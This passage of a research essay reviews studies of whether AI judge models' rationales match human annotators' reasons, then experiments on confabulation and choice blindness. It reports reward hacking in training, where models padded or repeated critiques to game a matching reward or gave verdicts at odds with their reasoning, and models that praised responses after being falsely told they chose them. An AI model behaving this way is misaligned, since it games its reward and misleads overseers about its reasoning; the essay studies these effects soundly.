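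The o3-mini rationale may well be a lucky one, since it credits B for claiming to be short without checking whether A was too long. The example also shows a problem with the measure. The fourth point is a fault in B, the reply the annotators preferred, so it can't have been a reason for preferring B, yet noticing it earned o3 a third of its score. GPT-5 was instructed to keep only problems when making the lists and to remove subjective comments. If an annotator had also liked B's clear layout, GPT-5 would probably have left that reason out.

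Wang, Liu and colleagues tested 19 models, and even the best reached a rationale consistency of only about 0.4. With an average of 4.37 points per list, that corresponds to fewer than two full matches per pair. A rationale is lucky only if it gives none of the real reasons, so a score of 0.4 doesn't mean that 60% of the rationales were lucky. The score also includes pairs that the model predicted wrongly. If a model predicted 80% of choices correctly and matched nothing on the rest, an overall score of 0.4 would mean 0.5 on the pairs it predicted correctly.

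The accuracy of o3-mini was similar to o3's, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. A filter that keeps rationales when the judgment is correct would therefore keep about as many from o3-mini as from o3, although o3's were much closer to what the annotators wrote. Wang, Liu and colleagues call correct judgments with incorrect reasons "deceptive alignment", a term that usually describes a model that pretends to share its developers' goals. These results don't suggest pretence, and a model that relies on superficial cues would produce the same scores.

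Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, found a similar gap using a different measure, spurious correctness, which is the share of correct predictions whose rationales miss the decisive reasons in a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3, Qwen3-14B predicted 74.1% of choices correctly, and its rate of spurious correctness was 40.0%. RRM-32B, a larger model specialised in judging replies, predicted 74.7% correctly, and its rate was 59.0%.

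More capable models generally did better on this measure, as did models that reasoned at length before answering. With thinking turned on, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 15.7% to 12.5%, and GPT-5's fell from 20.5% to 11.7%. The strongest models' written reasoning therefore agrees with human explanations more often than older models' reasoning does, although the strongest models were barely more accurate on HelpSteer3 than the small ones.

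### Training on correct predictions or on matching reasons

Many developers reward correct predictions when they train models to judge replies. This resembles applying the outcome filter repeatedly, which Wen and colleagues found makes sound reasoning more common in mathematics. The results are worse for preferences. The table shows what happened in two studies when researchers rewarded only correct predictions, and when they also required reasons that matched the ones people gave.

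| Measure | Before training | Correct predictions only | Correct predictions and matching reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 (higher is better) | 0.251 | 0.211 | 0.372 |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing (higher is better) | 0.239 | 0.168 | 0.253 |
| Spurious correctness, Qwen3-8B on HelpSteer3 (lower is better) | 45.8% | 44.6% | 34.6% |
| Spurious correctness, Qwen3-14B on HelpSteer3 (lower is better) | 40.0% | 46.9% | 29.2% |

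The first two rows come from Wang, Liu and colleagues and the last two from Lai and colleagues. Rewarding only correct predictions made the reasons worse in three of the four rows and left them about the same in the other. The declines were moderate, and there were too few training runs to treat them as a general rule. But the rows show no sign of the improvement we would expect if the argument for repeated filtering were right.

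Training also changed the content of the reasons. In the first study, the share of reasons that praised one reply without comparing it with the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0% after training on correct predictions alone. Wang, Liu and colleagues suggest that the model often picks a winner first and then praises it. They also found more reasons that concerned only style, and more that nobody could verify or refute from the replies. A sentence such as "Response B is more detailed" is easy to write and fits many choices, so a reward for correct predictions does not push a model toward something more specific.

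Three groups have tried rewarding the reasons as well. Wang and colleagues give a correct prediction a reward of 1 and add a bonus if its critique has an $F_1$ above 0.5. Wang, Liu and colleagues multiply the two rewards:

$$R_{\text{final}} = R_{\text{rationale}} \times R_{\text{outcome}}$$

Here $R_{\text{outcome}}$ is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise, while $R_{\text{rationale}}$ is higher when the model lists more of the human points and lists them early. A correct prediction with no matching reason gets a reward of 0. Lai and colleagues use the simplest rule, giving a reward of 1 if both the prediction and the rationale pass and 0 otherwise.

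Rewarding models for matching people's reasons also improved their predictions. The larger of the two models that Wang, Liu and colleagues trained had an accuracy of 82.0% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, with the combined reward and 75.7% with the reward for predictions alone. Wang and colleagues found a smaller gain for a 7B model, whose average accuracy across seven benchmarks was 63.4% with the bonus and 61.6% without it. (The paper gives the first average as 64.8%, but its seven scores average 63.4%.) These gains suggest that human reasons contain useful information that the choices alone don't provide.

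The combined reward raised rationale consistency by 12 points on HelpSteer3, the source of the training data, but by only 1.4 points on creative writing, where a different group of annotators made the judgments (first two rows of the table). Much of the larger gain could have come from learning what HelpSteer3 annotators tend to write, so these results don't show that the models learned to find people's reasons in general. Creative writing is also closer to the matters of taste for which people most want personalised explanations.

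Models can exploit a reward for matching, too. When Wang and colleagues rewarded recall alone, their model wrote an excessive number of critiques, presumably because some were bound to match. When they trained for longer with $F_1$, it repeated identical critiques, and they had to instruct the matching model to check for repetition first. Wang, Liu and colleagues also tried rewarding only the reasons, and their model gave verdicts inconsistent with its own reasoning. A model can therefore get a high matching score by writing what the annotators would write, without basing its prediction on those reasons.

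Human reasons are expensive to collect, and Wang and colleagues had them for only about 36,000 of their 164,000 training pairs. For the rest, they trained a second model, MetaRM, to estimate the reward a critique would have earned if human reasons had been available. They had to keep updating MetaRM during training because its estimates became less accurate as the critiques changed. The rewards for these pairs are therefore estimates based on the reasons annotators gave for other pairs.

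### Contracts with marked evidence

In *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence*, Nayakanti, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared rationales with evidence marked by people, on a task where the right answer depends much less on the person. They used ContractNLI, a public dataset that pairs each contract with the same 17 statements. Annotators recorded whether the contract supports, contradicts or doesn't mention each statement. If it supports or contradicts one, they also marked the passages that show this.

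The researchers hid the marked passages and had two open-weight models write verdicts with short explanations and quotations from the contract. They kept the attempts whose verdicts matched the record. If neither model's first attempt matched, they sampled up to 40 more. They kept at least one attempt for 96.5% of the 7,191 training questions.

Of the questions with a surviving trace, 4,303 also had passages that annotators had marked. For each of these questions, Nayakanti and colleagues compared the quotations in the first surviving trace with the marked passages. In 83.0% of cases, the trace quoted at least one marked passage. Precision was 0.915, recall was 0.534 and $F_1$ was 0.675. Recall was low mostly because the traces tended to quote one passage, while annotators marked about two per question.

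These matches are hard to get by luck, since the median contract has 71 passages and a passage picked at random would be a marked one only about 3% of the time. By contrast, a model that knows nothing about an annotator will often be right if it writes that a reply is clearer or more complete.

Some of the 17% of traces that quoted no marked passage may also have been based on the right passage but misquoted it. When the researchers chose among the surviving traces by how closely their quotations matched the contract's text, the share with at least one marked passage rose to 90.4%. Choosing with knowledge of the human marks would have raised it only to 91.1%.

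We can't tell how much of this success is due to the outcome filter, because the study gives no matching figures for the same questions before filtering. The smaller of the two models had an $F_1$ of 0.493 without any filter or further training, but that figure comes from separate test contracts and includes questions where the model gave the wrong verdict and so often had nothing relevant to quote.

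A verdict about a contract also differs from a preference because the evidence for it is in the text. If a clause forbids sharing confidential information, it does so regardless of who reads the contract. Two careful readers should therefore mark the same clause as what makes the verdict correct, and a model can find it by reading closely. But two people who prefer reply A can have entirely different reasons, so a model can't find a person's reason just by reading the replies closely. The 83.0% is encouraging for document review but probably far too optimistic for personal preferences.

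Even with contracts, the accuracy of a model's verdicts was a poor guide to the quality of its evidence. GPT-5.2 was the most accurate of the models that Nayakanti and colleagues tested without further training, at 80.8%, but its evidence $F_1$ was only 0.493, the same as the small model with 74.7% accuracy. Gemma 4 31B had an accuracy of 78.6% and an evidence $F_1$ of 0.625.

The traces that passed the filter were also not especially valuable as training data. The small model reached 79.7% accuracy and an $F_1$ of 0.556 after training on those traces. It reached 89.6% and 0.564 after training on the verdicts alone, although none of those training examples contained a quotation. The difference in $F_1$ is small enough that it could be due to chance. In contrast, when Zhang and colleagues trained a model to imitate human raters, traces helped but ratings alone did not. Nayakanti and colleagues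 trained each version only once and on a single dataset, so they don't claim that either method is better. But their result shows that a model can get better at citing evidence without training on any rationales, so it is harder to attribute such an improvement to the rationales that passed the filter.

### How far to trust the matches

All of the HelpSteer3 comparisons use a model to judge whether two reasons are the same, and the results vary with how it does this. Wang and colleagues report that 26.10% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct predictions had flawed critiques, while Lai and colleagues report 12.4% on the same dataset. One likely cause is that Lai and colleagues check whether a rationale covers the decisive reasons, whereas $F_1$ also penalises extra ones. If the human critique rests on one serious error, and a model names that error along with two other arguments, recall is 1 and precision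 is 1/3, so $F_1$ is exactly 0.5. The model's critique would fail the threshold that Wang and colleagues use in training, even though it gives the human reason in full.

Wang and colleagues checked the matching on only 49 examples they had labelled by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with 45 of the labels when it compared key arguments by $F_1$. If its false-positive and false-negative rates are equal, a measured rate of 26% corresponds to a true rate of about 21%. The labels recorded whether a critique accurately identified problems in the replies, which isn't quite the same as whether it gave the annotator's reason. Without the human critiques to compare against, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with only 36 of the 49 labels and GPT-4o mini with 13, so asking a model whether a rationale seems right is a poor substitute for comparing it with what people wrote.

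Wang, Liu and colleagues tested the matching in another way, by replacing the model that does it. Scores from Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 as matchers were almost perfectly correlated ($R^2 = 0.983$), so the ranking of models is unlikely to depend on the choice of matcher, though both matchers could make the same errors.

Using one model for several roles is a more serious problem. Lai and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to write the reference explanations and to do the matching, and its own rate of spurious correctness on HelpSteer3, 5.6%, was the lowest of all the models. It may be the best model, but writing the references and judging the matches also gave it an obvious advantage. Two other datasets had no human explanations, so Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references from the recorded choices, which makes them backward rationales. A match with one shows that two models explain a choice the same way,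 and Gemini 3 Pro's rates of 1.7% and 1.6% on those datasets mostly show that its explanations match references it wrote itself.

The human lists combine several annotators' reasons, so a rationale that matches a list perfectly might not match any one annotator's reasons. For one of the pairs that Wang, Liu and colleagues print, a user had insisted that a "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. The first reply suggested that the politician Geoffrey Howe may have described himself as "mesmerized" by her. Three annotators commented, and GPT-5 merged their comments into three points: the "mesmerized" remark has no source, the reply never directly denies the hypnosis, and its discussion of metaphor is irrelevant. The third annotator had made only the first point. A rationale that gave only that annotator's reason would score 1 out of 3, which is below the average for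 the best models.

A developer who wants a sound judge of replies has little reason to care whether a good reason is on the annotators' list. Lai and colleagues' measure may be too harsh for that purpose when a rationale identifies a real fault that the annotators overlooked. But a different reason, however good, doesn't tell us what moved the person, unless the person also had that reason and didn't write it down. The measure may also be too lenient, because it can count a rationale and an annotator as agreeing when both mention accuracy but refer to different sentences.

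HelpSteer3 is probably a favourable test for the models. Its annotators judged which reply was better and knew they would have to explain their choice, which Wang, Liu and colleagues say encourages more careful evaluation. A chatbot user who clicks on a reply doesn't have to explain the choice and may make it on a whim. Models can also find factual errors and failures to follow instructions more easily than one user's liking for a certain tone. So mismatch rates could easily be higher for personal preferences than for HelpSteer3.

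Finally, an explanation can match a person's stated reason perfectly and still not give the real one, since experiments on how people explain their choices give grounds for doubting some stated reasons. Suppose one annotator preferred the second advertisement for its cheerful tone, then looked for a more defensible reason to write down and noticed that the first had omitted the name. Another annotator chose the second advertisement because the first had omitted the name. Both would write the same reason, and a model that cited the missing name would match both, even though the name was the real reason for only one of them.

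## Experiments in which people invent reasons for their choices

Annotators may knowingly write down a more defensible reason than their real one. People can also sincerely give a reason that played no part in their choice, which psychologists call confabulation. If annotators often confabulate, a model-written rationale that matches their stated reasons may only repeat their mistakes.

### Explaining yourself as an observer would

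In the stockings experiment that Sandis discusses, Nisbett and Wilson (*Telling More Than We Can Know*, 1977) asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when asked for reasons. When asked directly whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that people were following a shopper's habit of holding off on the first items they see. They had found the effect by accident, after failing to influence people with the smell of the garments.

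In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which the researchers had chosen to bring a particular answer to mind later. For example, they expected students who had learned "ocean-moon" to be more likely to name Tide as a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of students who gave the target answer rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the word pairs, but they almost never gave one as a reason for their answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

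The experiment shows that the students, as a group, left out something that had changed their answers, but not that any particular student was wrong. If 10% give the target answer without a cue, about half of those who gave it after the cue would probably have done so anyway, and some of them may really have thought of Tide because of its box.

People also said they were influenced by things that had no detectable effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib, and the omission made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene. But 86% of the students who had read the description said it had increased the emotional impact, and students who hadn't read it predicted that it would have.

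Nisbett and Wilson proposed that when people explain a choice, they may be judging what would plausibly have caused it, using theories about behaviour that they largely share with the people around them, rather than remembering how they made it. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people there may have asked themselves why people in general enjoy parties, then checked that nobody they disliked had come. Such an explanation can easily be true, but an observer who knew only that the person had enjoyed the party could have given the same one.

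If people have special knowledge of their reasons, their reports should be more accurate than an observer's guesses. Nisbett and Bellows tested this with a job application in which they varied five factors, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee during her interview. Women read the application, made four judgments about the applicant, and said how much each factor had affected each judgment. Observers who never saw the application guessed these effects from brief descriptions of the factors. The correlations between the two groups' average answers ranged from 0.77 to 0.99 across the four judgments, but both groups were accurate only about the judgment of the applicant's intelligence.

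These results are good evidence that people in the two groups used similar theories, but weaker evidence that nobody knew their own reasons. The correlations compare group averages for only five factors, and averaging would hide anything that individuals knew about themselves. Nisbett and Wilson also warned that they had deliberately picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. We therefore can't use their experiments to estimate how often people are wrong about everyday choices.

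Philosophers also disagree about what the stockings experiment shows. *Stranger than Fiction* allows for a reading close to Sandis's, in which a pair's position made it look brighter and "it was the brightest" was the real reason. Or people may have taken the question as a request to justify their choice rather than a request to report its cause. An annotator who has to explain a preference could easily do the same and write the best case for the preferred reply.

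*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused introspection about a decision with knowledge of its psychological causes. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are feeling and planning, as *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* points out, but doubted that people know the causes. On Davidson's account, though, a real reason is a cause of the choice, so a stated reason is the kind of claim Nisbett and Wilson doubted, even if people are right about everything else in their minds.

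### Swapping the chosen face

Some of the most dramatic confabulation occurs in split-brain patients. Surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of these patients' brains to treat severe epilepsy. In the best-known example, the right half of a patient's brain saw a snowy scene, while the left half, which controlled his speech, saw only a chicken's claw. His left hand picked a picture of a shovel to go with the snow. When the researchers asked why, he said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

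The researchers could tell that this explanation was wrong because they had controlled what each half of the brain saw. With healthy people, researchers usually have nothing to check an explanation against. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, report that attempts to test people's explanations by comparing people with observers were inconclusive, and they attribute this to the lack of explanations that researchers know to be false.

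They had found a way to produce such explanations a year earlier, with a card trick. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and swapped the chosen photograph in three of the pairs. A swap worked as follows:

1. The experimenter shows the participant two photographs, with a second card concealed behind them that shows the opposite face.
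2. The participant points to the face they find more attractive.
3. The experimenter lowers the photographs and slides the hidden card across the table, while the sleeve of the moving arm covers the photograph that the participant chose.
4. The participant picks up the card, which shows the face they rejected, and immediately explains why they chose it.

Johansson and colleagues dropped two participants who saw how the trick worked, which left 354 swaps. Participants noticed 46 of them (13%) at the time. Even those with unlimited time to choose between dissimilar faces noticed no more than 27%. The researchers then interviewed the participants, told them about the swaps and let them look through their photographs for any that seemed wrong. Counting everything that came up in these interviews, participants noticed at most 26%. The researchers call this effect choice blindness. Of the participants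 who noticed nothing, 84% said they would have noticed a swap.

Some of the explanations were certainly false, because they cited a feature that only the rejected face had. For example, someone who had chosen a blonde woman might give dark hair as the reason. Other participants cited a feature of the face they had really chosen, such as a smile, while holding a photograph of a solemn-looking woman. Many explanations could have applied to either face. Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or confidence between explanations of swapped and real choices.

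In the 2006 paper, Johansson and colleagues looked for subtler differences in explanations from 80 new participants. They compared the words and meanings in 163 explanations of swapped choices and 228 of real ones, and found very few differences. One participant, holding the photo they had rejected, said that the woman looked kind and reminded them of a good friend.

The similarity between explanations given with and without a swap doesn't show that people normally confabulate. Johansson and colleagues call that a radical reading, on which truthful explanations are the ones that need special evidence. Suppose someone chooses a woman because of her earrings, and explains the choice by looking at the photograph for something to like. They mention the earrings and are right, unless the photograph has been swapped for one of a woman without earrings, in which case they mention her eyes and are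 wrong. The same method produces both explanations, and they may sound equally sincere.

However, the method could also give a false reason without a swap, if the person chose the woman for her smile but then noticed her earrings. The experiments don't show how often this happens. But people explain choices they never made in much the same way as choices they did make, so a detailed, confident explanation is little evidence that the person is giving the real reason.

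### Jam, politics and later preferences

The effect also occurs with food and drink. In a supermarket, researchers had shoppers taste two jams, choose one, and explain their choice during a second tasting. *Magic on the Menu* describes jars with an opening at each end, which the experimenter secretly turned over before the second tasting so that shoppers got the jam they had not chosen. In a study that used both jams and teas, shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they noticed no more than half.

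Telling people that a choice will have consequences doesn't necessarily help them notice when their chosen item is swapped for another. Sauerland, Sagana and colleagues (2014), in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, had 87 German students aged 11 to 16 choose between items such as classroom chairs. They told some students that the headmaster would use their answers to make changes at the school. When the researchers swapped the chosen chair, 11% of these students noticed at once, compared with 10% of the others.

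People noticed more swaps when the questions concerned their convictions. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that participants in experiments on moral and political attitudes noticed 33–50% of the swaps at the time, but also defended positions opposite to the ones they had given. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017), magicians stopped pedestrians in Buenos Aires shortly before a presidential election. Each of the 56 participants marked how far they agreed with 12 political statements. The magician switched the form for a copy with some answers reversed, then asked the participant to justify several of them. Participants noticed 53 of the 131 reversed answers (40%), but they assumed they had made a mistake, and none suspected a trick.

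In a much larger online version, participants left 55% of the altered answers uncorrected. On average, they were less confident in these answers than in their real ones. Rieznik and colleagues interpret this as a sign that participants unconsciously detected the changes. But the researchers had moved every altered answer to just past the midpoint of the scale, so a simpler explanation could be that people feel less confident about any answer near the midpoint.

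Defending a swapped choice can also change what a person likes. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014), participants chose between pairs of faces on a computer. They then rated every face separately, on the same day and again about two weeks later. The table shows how much higher they rated the face they originally chose than the one they rejected, in standard deviations of their own ratings.

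| After choosing, the participant | Same day | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Explained nothing | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Explained the real choice | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Explained the swapped choice | 0.38 | 0.55 |

On the same day, explaining the swapped choice narrowed the gap between participants' ratings of the two faces, although they still preferred the face they had originally chosen. Explaining a real choice widened the gap. Both effects had disappeared two weeks later among the 25 people who returned. Participants saw one face again while they wrote their explanations, so seeing the face may have changed their ratings as much as defending it did.

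The evidence that swaps change important decisions is mixed. Researchers in Sweden found that reversing people's political answers shifted how they intended to vote. In Argentina, none of the 56 pedestrians switched candidates, and online participants with altered answers changed their voting intentions about as often (5%) as those with unaltered answers (3.9%).

Even a brief change could mislead someone who is testing rationales. Suppose a user chose reply A for its source, but tells a researcher that they chose it because it was short. If saying so makes them favour short replies for the rest of the session, a persona that mentions brevity will predict their next few choices, although brevity had nothing to do with the first one. Taya and colleagues measured only how much people liked particular faces, so it isn't clear whether an invented reason carries over to new choices.

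### Annotators who defended the response they had rejected

Wu applied the procedure to the task that produces preference pairs. Fifty people recruited online each read 20 pairs of AI responses side by side, from a public dataset released by Anthropic, and selected the better response in each pair. For half of the pairs, a new page showed a single response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and participants had to justify the choice. Four times per participant, the page showed the response they had rejected. The page had no A or B label and no longer showed the other response.

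Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected by this measure (95% confidence interval 86% to 94%). The interval treats the swaps as independent, but all 18 objections came from 11 of the 50 participants, so the true uncertainty is larger.

In one trial, the question was why people call Lucifer the "morning star". A participant chose a response about the planet Venus, which shines in the morning sky. The page then showed the other response, which wrongly stated that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised this response as "specific and accurate" and cited the claim about brightness.

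To see where the justifications came from, Wu had language models compare each one with both responses and look for content that belonged to only one of them. They didn't know whether the participant had objected. The results fell into four groups:

| What the justification referred to | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 | 9.0% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
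| The original text, which the participant had selected | 69 | 34.5% | Praise for detail about Columbus that only this response contained |
| The swapped text, which the participant had rejected | 42 | 21.0% | "It provides a clear list of steps" |
| Neither text in particular | 71 | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

The 91% is therefore a poor estimate of how often participants confabulated. Only 21% of the justifications clearly drew on the response the participant had rejected, while 34.5% drew on the one they had selected, even though it was no longer on the screen. Wu sees the second group as a sign that participants had implicitly detected the swap, but they may instead have written from memory without reading the page closely. In either case, the swap didn't supply their reason. But people can remember a feature of a response without having chosen it for that feature, so even these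 justifications may not give the real reason.

The 35.5% of reasons that referred to neither text are vague enough to fit almost any response. A model-written explanation for the same choice, such as "A is a good, informative response", would match many of them without showing why the person preferred A.

Sorting the justifications requires some judgment, and the language models did most of the sorting. A person checked all their classifications by hand, and a second group of models reviewed the justifications traced to the swapped text, which led to 13 changes. Wu acknowledges that further human checks would be useful. The exact share of justifications in each category is therefore less certain than the number of objections, which depended only on whether participants said the response was the wrong one.

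Many participants may also have had weak preferences. Their selections agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for random selection. A careful professional who can see both responses the whole time might notice more swaps. But a chatbot user who clicks on one of two replies may care no more about the choice than these participants did.

Wu concludes that preferences depend heavily on how researchers ask for them. The swaps are weak evidence for this, because participants had already chosen a response before each swap. They are better evidence that the justification someone writes after a choice can depend on what is on the screen while they write it.

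### Noticing without objecting

A participant who doesn't object may still have noticed the swap. Nine of Wu's participants never objected but described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. In Taya and colleagues' experiment, 12 of the 32 participants objected at least once, and another 12 mentioned the problem only when a form asked whether anything had gone wrong. More than half of the students that Sauerland and colleagues tested also identified the swap afterwards. Some of these later reports may be guesses, especially when the researchers had already hinted at a swap.

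Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, designed two experiments to find out how many people notice a swap but stay silent. Participants chose between pairs of colour photographs in the first experiment and pairs of black-and-white faces in the second, with eight swaps among 30 pairs. A camera measured their pupils, which widen when people are surprised. After the experiment, the researchers revealed that some choices had been swapped, showed participants all the pairs, and asked them to pick out the swapped ones.

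Participants objected to 56% of the swaps with photographs and 60% of those with faces. These rates are far higher than those in the original card trick, perhaps partly because participants looked at each swapped picture for five seconds before explaining their choice. Their pupils widened after swaps whether or not they objected. They also identified 135 of the 206 swaps they had not objected to. Grassi and colleagues conclude that many people who seem to miss a swap have noticed it and kept quiet.

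The case is strong for the photographs, where participants identified 115 of the 138 swaps they hadn't reported at the time and rarely picked a pair that hadn't been swapped. For the faces, which are closer to the original experiment, they identified only 20 of 68. Grassi and colleagues point out that unfamiliar faces are hard to remember, so participants may have noticed some of these swaps and then forgotten them.

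The pupil measurements are harder to interpret. In the experiment with faces, pupils widened even after swaps that participants neither mentioned nor identified later. An earlier study also found wider pupils after unreported swaps, but the researchers attributed this to mental effort and thought that participants were unaware of the swaps. A wider pupil shows that something about the picture affected the person, but not that the person knew what it was.

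People who miss a change can also keep some memory of their original answer. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, had participants rate how sympathetic faces seemed from 1 to 10, then altered three of each person's ratings by three points. Participants missed 157 of the 264 changes. Later, the researchers told them about the changes and asked them to recall their original ratings. Participants gave the exact rating for 43% of the changes they had missed and 52% of those they had noticed, a difference that could be due to chance. They gave the altered rating as their own in about 3% of cases. Some participants may have rated the faces afresh without remembering anything, but the altered ratings had clearly not replaced their own opinions.

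People may notice a swap and say nothing for several reasons. In Grassi and colleagues' photograph experiment, ten participants never objected, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Others thought they had pressed the wrong key. People may also be reluctant to accuse an experimenter of a mistake, although Sauerland and colleagues found no sign that students with a greater need for approval were less likely to object.

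Eight of those ten silent participants said they had made up reasons for the picture in front of them. They weren't confabulating, because they knew they hadn't chosen it. But someone who read only their explanations would be misled in the same way. So if Grassi and colleagues are right, people know their own choices better than the first experiments suggested, but the reasons they give are no more reliable.

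### Reasons that start from the outcome

A participant who defends a swapped choice and a model that writes a backward rationale both start with an outcome that someone else supplied and produce reasons that would make it sensible. They can usually do this whichever option they are given.

The comparison has limits. In a swapped trial, participants explain a choice they didn't make, so any reason they give for making it must be false. A model that writes a backward rationale usually has the person's actual choice, and may well guess the real reason. But the participant saw both options and chose between them, and may remember something about why, while the model has no such memory.

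A model writes a forward rationale without being given the outcome. In this it resembles Nisbett and Wilson's observers, who predicted how a situation would affect people without having been in it. The outcome filter can't give the model any memory of making the choice. A person explaining an ordinary choice starts from an outcome they brought about themselves. How much they know about their reasons depends on how much of the choice they remember and how far they fill the gaps with plausible theories.

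Models can also defend choices they didn't make. Wu had fifteen language models choose between two responses, then calmly told each one that it had preferred the response it had rejected. In one conversation, DeepSeek-V3 dismissed a response as unhelpful and repetitive, then praised it as focused and clear after being told it had chosen it. Models rarely accepted the false choice when their original reasoning was still in the conversation, and nine of the fifteen almost always corrected the error. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false choice 1.5% of the time with its reasoning present and 51.7% of the time when only its choice remained. Even without their reasoning, six models corrected the error nearly every time.

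If people explain their choices with shared theories about behaviour, a match between a model's rationale and a person's stated reason is harder to interpret. Language models learn from what people write, including their explanations of why they like things, so they probably absorb many of the same theories. Suppose 100 users choose reply A, 60 because it is clear and 40 only because it came first. If nobody realises that the order mattered, all 100 may say they chose A because it was clear. A model that always gives that explanation would then match all 100 stated reasons but only 60 real ones. Comparing its rationales with the stated reasons wouldn't reveal the 40 errors, because the users made the same mistake.

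## When people report their reasons accurately

Nisbett and Wilson picked situations where they expected people to be wrong about their reasons. When people make more ordinary choices, such as which home to rent, they often know a good deal about what mattered to them.

### Reporting the weights behind a hundred choices

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between two options and then describe how they had made them. Two studies used hypothetical homes and a third used real films, with 235 to 251 people in each study after exclusions. A table described every option by nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. The researchers told people to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it.

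To check the reports, Morris and colleagues estimated from the choices how much weight each person gave each attribute. In the basic model, option $A$ has the value

$$V(A) = w_1a_1 + w_2a_2 + \dots + w_9a_9$$

Here $a_k$ is how much of attribute $k$ the option has, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $w_k$ is the person's weight for it, from −1 to 1. Someone who hates traffic would have a negative weight for it. The chance of choosing $A$ over $B$ depends on the difference in value:

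$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(V(A)-V(B))}}$$

A larger $\beta$ means the person picks the higher-valued option more consistently. Fitting the model means, roughly, finding the weights that make the person's 100 choices most probable.

People often take shortcuts when they choose, so the researchers allowed for three. A person might consider only one attribute, give equal weight to every attribute they consider, or note which option is better on an attribute but not by how much. Using these shortcuts alone, in combination, or not at all gives six possible methods. Similar studies in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everyone used the full calculation, with no shortcuts. Only 40% of the participants in this study did, so the older studies probably misjudged how much people knew about their choices.

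| | Homes, first study | Homes, second study | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| The same, for each person's three most heavily weighted attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| People who named the fully correct method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half the people in the home studies based their choices on a single attribute, and they could get a perfect correlation just by naming it. But excluding these people lowers the correlations only slightly. People described their method less accurately. They named the right method two to three times as often as they would have by guessing (one in six), but more than half got some part of it wrong.

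Individuals' accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance. None of the traits Morris and colleagues tested, including how insightful people considered themselves, reliably predicted who was accurate. So a researcher can't identify the accurate reports by asking people how well they know themselves.

Many experts expected people to report their weights much less accurately than they did. The researchers described the home studies to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for the weights. The highest prediction was 0.80, made by three of the scientists. On average, the scientists predicted that 36% of people would name the right method, which was almost exactly right.

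### Observers who saw every choice

People might report their weights accurately without any special knowledge of their own minds. They could work the weights out from the choices they remember, or rely on common ideas about homes. Morris and colleagues therefore paired new participants with the original ones. These observers saw all 100 of their partner's choices, then reported the weights and method they thought the partner had used. Unlike the original participants, the observers earned more money for accurate answers.

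The observers did worse than the people who had made the choices. Their average correlation with the fitted weights was about 0.63 for homes, compared with 0.80 for the choosers, and about 0.32 for films, compared with 0.57. They also named the right method less often. People evidently knew something about their choices that observers couldn't get from the record and common sense.

People's advantage over observers in reporting their reasons may not come from introspection. A person might know from past experience that they can't stand small homes. Morris and colleagues doubt that such knowledge explains the whole advantage, because people with more experience of these choices were no more accurate, and observers who were demographically similar to their partners did no better than other observers. They consider introspection the plausible explanation, but not a proven one. For someone checking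 a rationale, whether people know their reasons matters more than how they know them.

Like the observers, a language model that writes a persona from a user's past choices has to infer the user's reasons. It may do this better than a paid volunteer, but the finding is a reason to ask the user as well.

### A standard fitted to choices

The fitted weights are also only inferred from choices. If two ways of thinking lead to the same choices, the fit can't distinguish them, so a person gets no credit for knowing which one they used.

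Morris and colleagues tested their procedure on simulated choosers whose weights and methods they knew. It recovered the weights almost perfectly and identified the right shortcuts for more than 80% of the choosers. This shows that the procedure works for anyone who keeps the same weights throughout and uses one of the six methods. But real people may change their minds halfway, or care about the kitchen only if the home is large. The researchers argue that such departures add noise, so people's true accuracy is probably higher than measured.

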